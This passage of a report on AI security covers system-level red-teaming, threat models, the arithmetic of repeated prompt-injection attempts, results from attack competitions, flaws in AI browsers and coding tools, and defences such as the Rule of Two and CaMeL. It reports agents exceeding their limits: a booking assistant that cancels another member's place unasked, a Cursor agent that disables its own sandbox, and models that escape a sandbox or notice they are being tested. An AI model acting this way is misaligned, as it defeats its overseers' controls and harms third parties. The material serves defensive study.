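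Others think AI needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own bug bounties, because old procedures could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. In a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who founded the AI security company Gray Swan, said that AI security is not just "cybersecurity with AI" because agents bring a new class of vulnerabilities. They may be right about the vulnerabilities, but that is a reason to put AI specialists on the red team rather than keep two separate teams.

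Red-teaming does not guarantee that a system is safe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) found so little agreement about what the term covers that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect nobody. Critics of guardrails often make the same accusation against refusal training. A company can avoid this accusation by publishing what its red team attacked and what the company changed afterwards.

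### John V's full stack

John V of BT6 says his group tests the "full stack", meaning the model and everything connected to it. In the Latent Space interview, he says that whatever a developer attaches to a model, such as email, a browser or other tools, becomes new attack surface. His approach is close to what Wang and Sinha recommend, but he adds two useful points.

One rule of thumb, attributed from memory to someone at Nvidia, is that the more useful results a system can produce, the more ways there are to attack it. Nobody has measured this relationship, but it explains why security work at the system level is unpopular, because removing a permission makes an assistant safer but usually less helpful.

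John V wants to protect the public from "rogue models" as well as protect models from attackers. A system test should therefore include cases where the agent causes harm without an attacker. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book outside the permitted dates. Without being asked, it also cancelled another member's place on a waiting list, which moved its user up. A test that looked only for malicious instructions would have missed this.

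### A system test step by step

Suppose a firm of 200 accountants installs an assistant that reads each employee's email, calendar and shared files. It can write and send messages, but must ask the employee before sending anything outside the firm. The firm hires a red team.

The team starts by listing what the firm could lose (money and its clients' tax records) and what the assistant can do. They find that it can read the payroll folder and set up automatic forwarding. Nobody intended to give it these permissions, but whoever connected it accepted the default settings. ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents for clients, often finds that a system can do more than its product team intended.

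Next the team asks who might attack, why, and what they can do. A fraudster may want the firm to pay a false invoice, and a competitor may want the client list. Anyone can email the firm almost for free, but a stranger cannot normally see how the assistant reacted. The team also considers ordinary users, since they can cause failures by accident.

It then traces each piece of untrusted content to the actions it might cause. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend starting from the possible damage and working backwards, so that the team spends its time on attacks that matter. For the accountants, part of the result looks like this:

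| What the assistant reads | Who can write it | What it might make the assistant do |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone | Send client files to an outside address |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Cancel or move meetings |
| Shared documents | Staff and some clients | Put false bank details on an invoice |
| The firm's instructions to the assistant | The IT department | Nothing harmful, unless the assistant can edit them itself |

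Before the attack, the team and the firm set up test accounts with invented clients, agree which actions are forbidden and decide when to stop. The team also needs permission to test the system. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation for a testing service, tells customers to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test.

The team then sends emails with hidden instructions and watches what the assistant does. The team repeats each attack many times, because a message that fails once can work the next time. It also looks for ordinary software flaws. In some tests, it gives the assistant a legitimate goal, blocks the obvious way to achieve it and sees whether the assistant stops, asks for help or works around the block. ZwillGen uses this method because agents often find routes the testers had not thought of.

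When an attack succeeds, the team records the damage as well as the model's output, because emailing a client's file to a stranger is worse than writing a bad draft that nobody sends. It also notes which controls failed and keeps the messages, logs and times so that the firm's engineers can reproduce the result.

The right repair depends on the cause. Engineers can patch a software flaw or remove an unnecessary permission. A model that follows hidden instructions may need more training. The team then repeats the old attacks and tries new ones, because a repair can introduce another weakness. Microsoft's red team calls these rounds of testing and repair "break-fix cycles."

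The firm still has to monitor the assistant after the test ends. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) points out that red-teaming is done only periodically and covers only the attacks its planners foresaw. The firm may later connect a new tool, and attackers may invent a method that the testers didn't try.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

Suppose the test finds that hidden instructions steer the model towards sending a client file to a stranger in 5% of attempts. The employee sees the approval request and stops 90% of these actions. The chance that one attempt succeeds is then:

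0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.005, or 0.5%

This sounds small, but sending another email costs the attacker almost nothing. If each attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 200 attempts this gives 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The firm should expect one stolen file per 200 attempts on average.

The firm could try to improve each protection, or it could remove the assistant's ability to send mail to strangers. The table compares the results for this one kind of harm.

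| Protection | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| Approval stops 90% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Approval stops 90%, and the model falls for half as many attacks | 0.25% | 39% |
| Approval stops 99% | 0.05% | 10% |
| The assistant cannot send mail to strangers | 0% | 0% |

To reduce the risk to 1% over 200 attempts without removing the permission, the firm would need to cut the attack success rate to about one in 20,000 per attempt, a hundredth of the original system's rate.

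The zero in the last row depends on two conditions. The mail server must enforce the restriction, because a hidden instruction might override an instruction to the model not to write to strangers. The assistant must also have no other way to reach outsiders. If it can set up automatic forwarding or send them calendar invitations, the attacker may use those. The model is no more robust than before, and hidden instructions will still steer it about ten times in 200 attempts. They could cause harm inside the firm, for example by changing an invoice.

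The restriction also prevents the assistant from answering a new client's first email, which may be one of the main reasons the firm bought it. Letting the assistant draft these replies for employees to send would restore some of the benefit, but some of the risk would return if employees sent the drafts without reading them.

### Where independence fails

The 63% figure depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. That assumption could be wrong in several ways, so the firm might be safer or less safe than the figure implies.

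Suppose the approval step stops 90% of harmful actions because 180 of the 200 accountants check every request carefully and the other 20 approve everything. An attacker who sends 200 emails to one randomly chosen accountant has about a 10% chance of success, because the attack almost always works if that accountant is careless and almost always fails otherwise. An attacker who sends one email to each accountant has a 64% chance. An attacker who finds out who is careless and sends all 200 emails to that person is almost certain to succeed. The approval step's average across the staff is 90% in all three cases, so the firm needs to know how failures are distributed among the accountants as well as how common they are.

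Attackers can also learn from failure. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at OpenAI in which one AI model tried to make another break its instructions. One attacker made separate attempts without learning from them, while another saw how the target responded and revised its attack. With the same number of attempts, the attacker that learned succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. A calculation that assumes attempts are independent would underestimate such an attacker's chance of success.

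An attacker who emails the accountants from outside the firm doesn't see the assistant's responses, which makes it harder to learn what works. But if the firm bought a standard product, the attacker can buy it too and practise on a private copy. Defenders can also learn from the attacker's attempts. If monitoring flags the first few and blocks the sender, the attacker may never reach 200 attempts.

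The two protections may not be independent either. If the firm measured the 90% by showing employees obviously suspicious requests, the figure may not hold for the requests that a successful attack produces. An instruction clever enough to fool the model may also lead it to write a convincing explanation for the employee. If employees stopped only half of these actions, each attempt would have a 2.5% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would exceed 99%.

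Wang and colleagues argue that two safeguards that miss the same attacks may be no better than one. They recommend testing each safeguard separately and all of them together. ZwillGen considers human approval a particularly weak barrier, because an agent may split a serious action into ordinary-looking steps that each seem safe to approve.

### What Microsoft found in 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations, including both bare models and complete applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft report that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated mathematical attacks, and that the best attacks tend to combine weaknesses in several parts of a system.

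In one operation, the testers found out which internal functions an application had, used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone might have shown that it followed hidden instructions, but not that this exposed private data.

In another case, an application that used AI to process videos relied on outdated video software. An attacker could use a specially made video file to gain access to the service's internal resources. Refusal training would not have helped because the flaw was outside the model. The developers updated the software and isolated it from the network.

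Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside research showing that an eavesdropper on encrypted conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot could work out much of what the AI had written from the lengths of the encrypted packets. The flaw was in how the services transmitted text, so they could fix it only by changing the transmission.

These cases show that system tests find serious flaws that model tests cannot, but not how common such flaws are. Microsoft chose which cases to describe, and it doesn't say what share of the problems came from the model rather than the software around it. Its team also found weaknesses in models themselves. One usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same request appeared in an image.

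The Microsoft team concludes from its experience that designers should assume a language model that reads untrusted text might produce any output and reveal any private information it has access to. Designers then have to make sure that even the worst output does little damage. For the accountants, this would mean keeping payroll files away from an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

### GPT-Red

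The most detailed figures from 2026 come from OpenAI, which trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and uses it only internally. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward when its attacks on a group of other models worked, and those models earned one when they resisted and still finished their original task. As the defending models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as the final training stage of OpenAI's recent main models, so few other organisations could afford to copy it.

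The rules limited GPT-Red to what a real attacker might control, such as one web page, one email or a few unimportant files. It could not change the user's own instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the GPT-Red model found a successful attack on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, while human testers found one in 13%. Part of the difference comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, from which OpenAI developed GPT-Red, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, and considerably better when it could try its attacks on the target first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

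The competition scenarios gave the target tools to use, but they were still simulations. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real business, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals:

- cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents
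- ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents
- cancelling another customer's order

GPT-Red got the price cut by pretending to be a trusted administrator. The underlying model accepted the claim too readily, but the system also let it change prices without checking who had made the request. If separate software had verified the administrator's identity, the trick should have failed even if the model accepted the claim. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and in July new safeguards were being tested. The test involved one machine in a friendly office, so it shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often attacks on businesses in general would succeed.

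OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against the new model, close to the 5% in the accountants' example. Wallace and colleagues say the test overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because it left out the safeguards around the model. But OpenAI had kept some attacks out of the training, and in some of the hardest sets of these, GPT-5.6 resisted as few as just over half.

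OpenAI reports a much lower failure rate, 0.05%, for attacks that the user types directly. Even at that rate, 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Still, training the model produced these large improvements, which is evidence that system security isn't the only kind worth having.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it, while Microsoft publishes its red-teaming software, PyRIT, for anyone to use. Sinha and colleagues favour open tools because in ordinary cybersecurity they have helped defenders find and repair flaws before release. But the same researchers say many AI flaws can't be fully repaired, and the argument is weaker for those. A public GPT-Red would help small companies test their products, but it would also help attackers target untested products.

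### Whether system security can replace guardrails

System security can provide most of the protection against hijacking, because the owner of a mail assistant wants it to be safe and controls its permissions. But some assistants need dangerous permissions to be useful. A sales assistant, for example, has to write to strangers, so the firm depends partly on the model's own resistance to hijacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect better defences to combine changes to the model with changes to the system.

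Misuse is harder for system-level red-teaming to address, because the person who controls the system may be the attacker. Microsoft's red team, for example, persuaded a language model to take part in a scam and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a conversation. Every component did what the system's owner wanted, so a system-level red team working for that owner would have found nothing to fix. Requiring approval before each call would not have helped, because the owner would have given it.

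The provider of a hosted model can do more to stop a swindler because it controls part of the swindler's system. It can watch for a pattern of fraud across many conversations and close the account, just as Anthropic closed the accounts of the espionage group GTG-1002.

Wang and colleagues think that a model has to refuse every harmful request only when one answer could cause disproportionate harm. Most misuse takes many requests, and a provider that notices after the tenth can still prevent much of the damage. This argument supports looser refusals for something like spam if the monitoring is good, but not for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon, because the user would still have them after being banned.

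Someone who runs an open model privately escapes the provider's monitoring and can remove the model's refusals. The remaining system-level defences are those used by the people under attack. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a company can require a second person to confirm new payment details. These measures work regardless of which model the scammer uses, but they protect only those who have adopted them.

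## The security of AI apps and browsers

Companies now widely sell assistants like the accountants', along with coding agents and AI browsers, in which an agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user. Researchers have attacked all three, in organised tests and as finished products.

### Why prompt injection is hard to eliminate

Programmers can reliably prevent injection in older software. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by customer name. If its program pastes the name into a database command, a customer can type something that the database will run as part of the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command first, with an empty slot for the name. The database interprets the command before it receives the name, so it treats whatever the customer types only as a name. Some programmers forget to do this, but the attack always fails where they do it consistently.

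A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and the same weights process all of it. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train the model to follow the user rather than the page. But following the user is a learned tendency, like refusal. No separate mechanism enforces it, and attackers look for wording that makes it fail.

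A strict separation would also be hard to define. A user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for an online recipe wants the page to influence what the agent does, and one who asks it to deal with a client's email wants it to act on the client's reasonable requests. Whether a sentence in that email is legitimate depends on what the user would have wanted, which can't be determined from a marker in the text.

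Other software can't easily catch the mistake either, because the agent logs in with the user's own password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a fundamental weakness. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Developers can still make attacks rarer and limit what a successful attack achieves.

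### Refusals that fail in a browser

Early browser agents showed that training for one setting may not carry over to another. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent, such as sending a scam email or repeatedly clicking an advertisement to commit fraud. They built 40 imitation websites so that the agents could not hurt anyone, and compared each agent with the same model used as a chatbot.

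When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and an agent based on o1-preview attempted 63. The researchers counted attempts, so the agents may have failed at some of these tasks.

The user was the attacker in these tests, so they concerned misuse. They also matter for hijacking, because they show that a company can't assume a model will behave the same way in an app as it did in a chat window.

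What agents read may be part of the explanation. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) measured how likely two small open models were to begin a reply with a refusal. For the smaller one, Qwen-2.5-7B, the probability fell from 83% to 18% after it fetched a web page related to the harmful request. After an unrelated page it was still 77%, so browsing alone did not cause the drop. The test used 50 cases per model that had already shown the problem, so the average effect across all cases would be smaller.

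Newer models refuse more often. HackerNoon reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without any outside safeguards, refused 88% of malicious requests to an agent that controls a computer. Kumar and colleagues used a different test, so the two results can't show exactly how much has changed. Progress has also not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model refused malicious agent requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which is the other side of the trade-off that Hugging Face ran into.

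### What the competitions found

Gray Swan has organised large public competitions to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 frontier models to break their rules. Attacks hidden in third-party content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed directly. Developers had evidently done more to protect models from users than from third-party content. With ten tries, a selection of the attacks had a success rate close to 100% against most models.

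*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder goal. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful while keeping any sign of the attack out of its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a single marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

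Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models acted as agents that used business tools, wrote code or controlled a computer screen. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI judge checked whether its answer revealed the attack. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

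Because of the concealment rule, these rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the other conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 that share was 24%, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A user who read only the agent's answers would have missed about a quarter of those actions.

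The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant knows neither the conversation nor the action. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn. They did not test longer attacks, in which the attacker could respond to what the agent did. They also switched off most of the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the models more vulnerable. When they later replayed a set of successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

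The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers didn't run out of ideas. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers take this as a sign of a shared weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. They conclude that developers need to build defences into the design of the system as well as train models better.

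More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. CAISI, which helped to analyse the results, concludes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that buyers should compare models' security separately from their capability.

### Attackers who adapt

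Competitions have an advantage over fixed lists of attacks because people change their approach when it fails. A defence may stop every attack its designers knew and still fail against a new one. A company has to release its defence first, and attackers can then study it, which is how *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) got its title. The paper tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks designed to adapt, and broke them. According to Dziemian and colleagues, such attacks easily got past defences whose inventors had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

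Anthropic tests its browser agent against a somewhat adaptive attacker, a program that gets 100 attempts in each scenario and combines techniques that have worked before. In its published tests of Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. Anthropic's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9%. Sonnet with the improved safeguards was thus much harder to hijack than Opus without any, which supports the case for system-level security.

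Results for other kinds of agent vary enormously:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
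| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Later Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |

The first three rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card. The same model was impossible to hijack in one setting and easy to hijack in another, so a single score for a model is a poor guide to how well a particular product resists hijacking.

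The figures also show that attempts are not independent. If every attempt on the screen-controlling agent had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that all 200 attempts failed in some scenarios, while in others an attempt succeeded early on. A company could use such results to find the tasks on which its agent is weakest and stop giving it those tasks.

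Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better in the browser. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a fair random sample of real situations, zero out of 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for situations that Anthropic didn't think of, rather than choosing them at random.

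Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, though Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has also improved.

Tests may become harder to interpret as models improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

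Other companies have published less about browsers. When VentureBeat compared what developers had released by the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, including browser agents. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, from known attacks on its connections to other services, and Google had published nothing for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since published its GPT-Red results for GPT-5.6. It also claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better at resisting jailbreaks, but a model that resists hostile users may still follow malicious instructions in a web page.

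Anthropic looks worse than its competitors in some headlines because it reports what happens after 200 attempts. A buyer should probably trust a company more for publishing a figure of 57% than for publishing none.

### Flaws in products already on sale

An AI app can be badly built even if its model ignores every hidden instruction. In 2026, the research firm Forever Security examined the browsers inside five coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Ordinary browsers treat every page as hostile, but these companies had relaxed the rules to let the AI preview a programmer's work. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the researchers found a way past the protections in all five.

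In Cursor, a malicious web page could lead the agent to propose a command that would run as soon as the user pressed Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not always work, but when it did, it could start any program with the user's full privileges. Forever reported the flaw on 10 September, and Cursor patched it on 1 October.

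A sandbox gives little protection if the agent can switch it off. Training can make an agent less likely to do so. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. But 3.1% is still a lot for an agent that runs hundreds of tasks a day, and it is simpler to keep the sandbox's controls where the agent can't access them.

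The flaw in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop was an ordinary software mistake. If a user clicked on one malicious file in a project, that file could read the rest of the disk, including the keys programmers use to log in to other systems. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

Microsoft and Anthropic both rejected Forever's reports because users first have to confirm that they trust a project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, answered that the tools are unusable without that confirmation, so everybody gives it. He has a good point, because an approval step that people must always accept doesn't separate safe projects from dangerous ones. Anthropic did accept a report that another firm, Noma Security, submitted a day after Forever's.

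OpenAI fared better with ChatGPT. Its optional Lockdown Mode, meant for people with very sensitive information, restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables live browsing, file downloads and the agent, which leaves an injected instruction few ways to send data out. But the security firm Check Point found a way around it through a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web pages written in code. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to steal data or deliver malware. OpenAI fixed it on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything.

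Two other reports show that the problem extends beyond a few companies. In June, LayerX researchers got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to leak login credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In September, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) described how a single browser extension could take over the AI features of five products. A user would have to install the extension first, but people routinely install extensions.

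These demonstrations, all by researchers, show that system-level protections have bugs of their own, though engineers can usually fix these bugs completely. They don't measure how often criminals succeed.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Some designs limit the damage that a fooled model can do, as Microsoft's red team recommends. Meta's Rule of Two is the simplest. It takes its name from a similar policy for Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome browser. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

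- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The accountants' mail assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, opens client files and sends messages. Removing any one of them would make the assistant safer but less useful to the firm. If it read only messages from colleagues, it could not help with new clients. If it could not open client files, it could answer only general questions. If it could not send messages, employees would have to send each draft themselves.

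Evoke Security (2025), which sells security services for AI agents, objects to keeping all three and adding approval, an option that would tempt most firms. It argues that this moves the burden to users, "which we know fails". The accountants who approve everything and the programmers who trust every project are examples of this failure. Approval works better when requests are rare and specific. OpenAI's Safe Url feature, as Blockchain.News describes it, acts only when an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then shows the user exactly what the agent would send, or blocks the transfer.

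Meta's diagram labels every combination of two properties "safe", which overstates their safety. An agent that reads strangers' emails and private files but cannot send anything could still give its user a summary with false bank details, and the user might then pay the wrong person. The rule is meant to prevent the worst outcomes, such as the theft of a whole mailbox, and it does that well if ordinary software enforces it.

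CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep more of the assistant's usefulness by using two models and a layer of ordinary software to separate commands from data, as databases do. Suppose an accountant tells the assistant, "Send my client the document she asked for in her last email."

1. The first model receives only the accountant's request. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: find the client's last email, find out which document she wants, fetch it, and send it to her address.
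2. The second model reads the email and returns the name of the document. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. The software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every action against the firm's rules before carrying it out.

The plan corresponds to the database command, and the email can only fill the slot. If the email contains a hidden instruction to write to someone else, the instruction has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the first model never reads the email. The attacker might still get the second model to return the name of the payroll file. But the software records that this name came from outside the firm, and a rule can stop it from sending a confidential file named by an outsider.

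Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

This approach makes the assistant less useful mainly for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. An instruction such as "Do whatever the client asks in this email" defeats the purpose, because the next step depends on text that the first model must not read. Browsing raises the same problem, because an agent often has to look at a page before deciding where to click. The firm must also write the rules. If they are too strict, the assistant will keep stopping to ask for approval, and employees may start approving requests without reading them.

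CaMeL has technical limits as well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises it for writing plans in a simplified form of the programming language Python, because some features of Python make it hard to prove where information will end up. A purpose-built language would allow stronger guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* looks at companies that use several agents together. An attacker can plant an instruction in a database that one agent reads, and that agent's messages can then carry the instruction to another.

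Browser makers could also build on the same-origin policy, which already prevents a script from one website from reading a user's data on another. An AI browser's agent works across tabs as its user does, so it can read a bank statement in one tab and type it into a public forum in the next. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) applies the policy to agents. This would likely restrict legitimate uses too, because people want a browser agent so that it can carry information from one site to another, such as dates from an airline to a calendar.

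### What open weights change

The open models tested so far have generally been easier to hijack than the best closed ones. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulation, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. However, the four American models in the evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so it compared countries more than it compared open and closed models.

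By July 2026, the gap had narrowed for at least one open model, GLM-5.2. In a simulated office, CAISI hid 31 published attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked on the model. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other Chinese open models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one kind of attack.

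CAISI tested the closed models with their makers' external safeguards switched on and the open models with none, because people who run open weights themselves get no such safeguards unless they add them. The results therefore can't show whether the closed models did better because their weights are more resistant or because of the safeguards. Anthropic's browser figures suggest that safeguards can make a large difference.

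F5, which sells security products, ranks GLM-5.2 much lower than CAISI does, possibly because its index combines prompt injection with jailbreaks. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 47 on that index, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 scored 81 and Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, scored 93. The 34-point gap between the two open models is larger than the 12-point gap between Qwen3.5 and Claude. In the 2026 competition, the model that attackers hijacked most often, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also closed. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights.

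Publishing a model's weights helps attackers rehearse. Someone who knows which open model a company uses can practise on the same weights as often as they like, and can use them to search for weak points automatically. With a closed model, the provider may notice the practice or change the safeguards before the real attack.

An attacker with a perfect copy of the model may still not know the rest of the system, such as the company's instructions to the model, its filters or the agent's permissions. Attacks are also somewhat unreliable. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time.

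None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weak open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest closed models. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. These results partly reduce the concern that attackers will study open models to find weaknesses in closed ones. For hijacking, the main danger at present is that attacks developed on robust closed models will be used against people who rely on less robust models, many of which are open. Stronger open models could change this, and the competition tested only attacks that participants developed by hand, without using the models' internals.

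The organisers had to decide what to publish, the question that divided BT6 and Anthropic. They released the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and shared everything with the British and American testing institutes. This gives outsiders much more to work with than Anthropic did after its challenge, but it also leaves people who still run that version of Qwen exposed to the published attacks.

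Defenders who hold the weights also have some advantages. They can keep confidential mail on their own machines, examine how the model reacts to an injection, and train it further on attacks they expect. Meta trained SecAlign-70B, an open model, this way to resist injection. Some attacks on it still succeeded in the competition, and they began to succeed more often after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants found an approach that worked and kept using it. Few companies could do this training better than Meta, and a company that retrains a model without enough care may weaken it.

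Isolation is the more practical advantage, and it doesn't depend on the model's quality. A firm can run an open model on a computer with no internet connection, so the model can read confidential files but can't send them anywhere. CaMeL's checks also work outside the model and don't need access to its internals, so a firm can use them with an open or a closed model. They will stop a forbidden action even if the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

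## The security of robots run by AI models

CaMeL's software can check whether a file is going to a permitted address. Such a check is harder to write for a robot, because the same movement can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, a robot can safely lower a potato into a bowl of water, but not a phone.

### Two ways to control a robot

In one common design, a language model plans and a conventional controller moves the robot. The maker gives the model a list of commands it can use, such as one that sends the robot to a named place. If a user asks whether the back door is shut, the model writes a short sequence of these commands, and the controller turns the wheels and steers around furniture.

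In the other design, a single vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs that output seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's gripper, three for its angle, and one for whether it is open or closed.

Some robots combine a reasoning model with a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the reasoning model talks to people and plans the steps, and the VLA carries them out.

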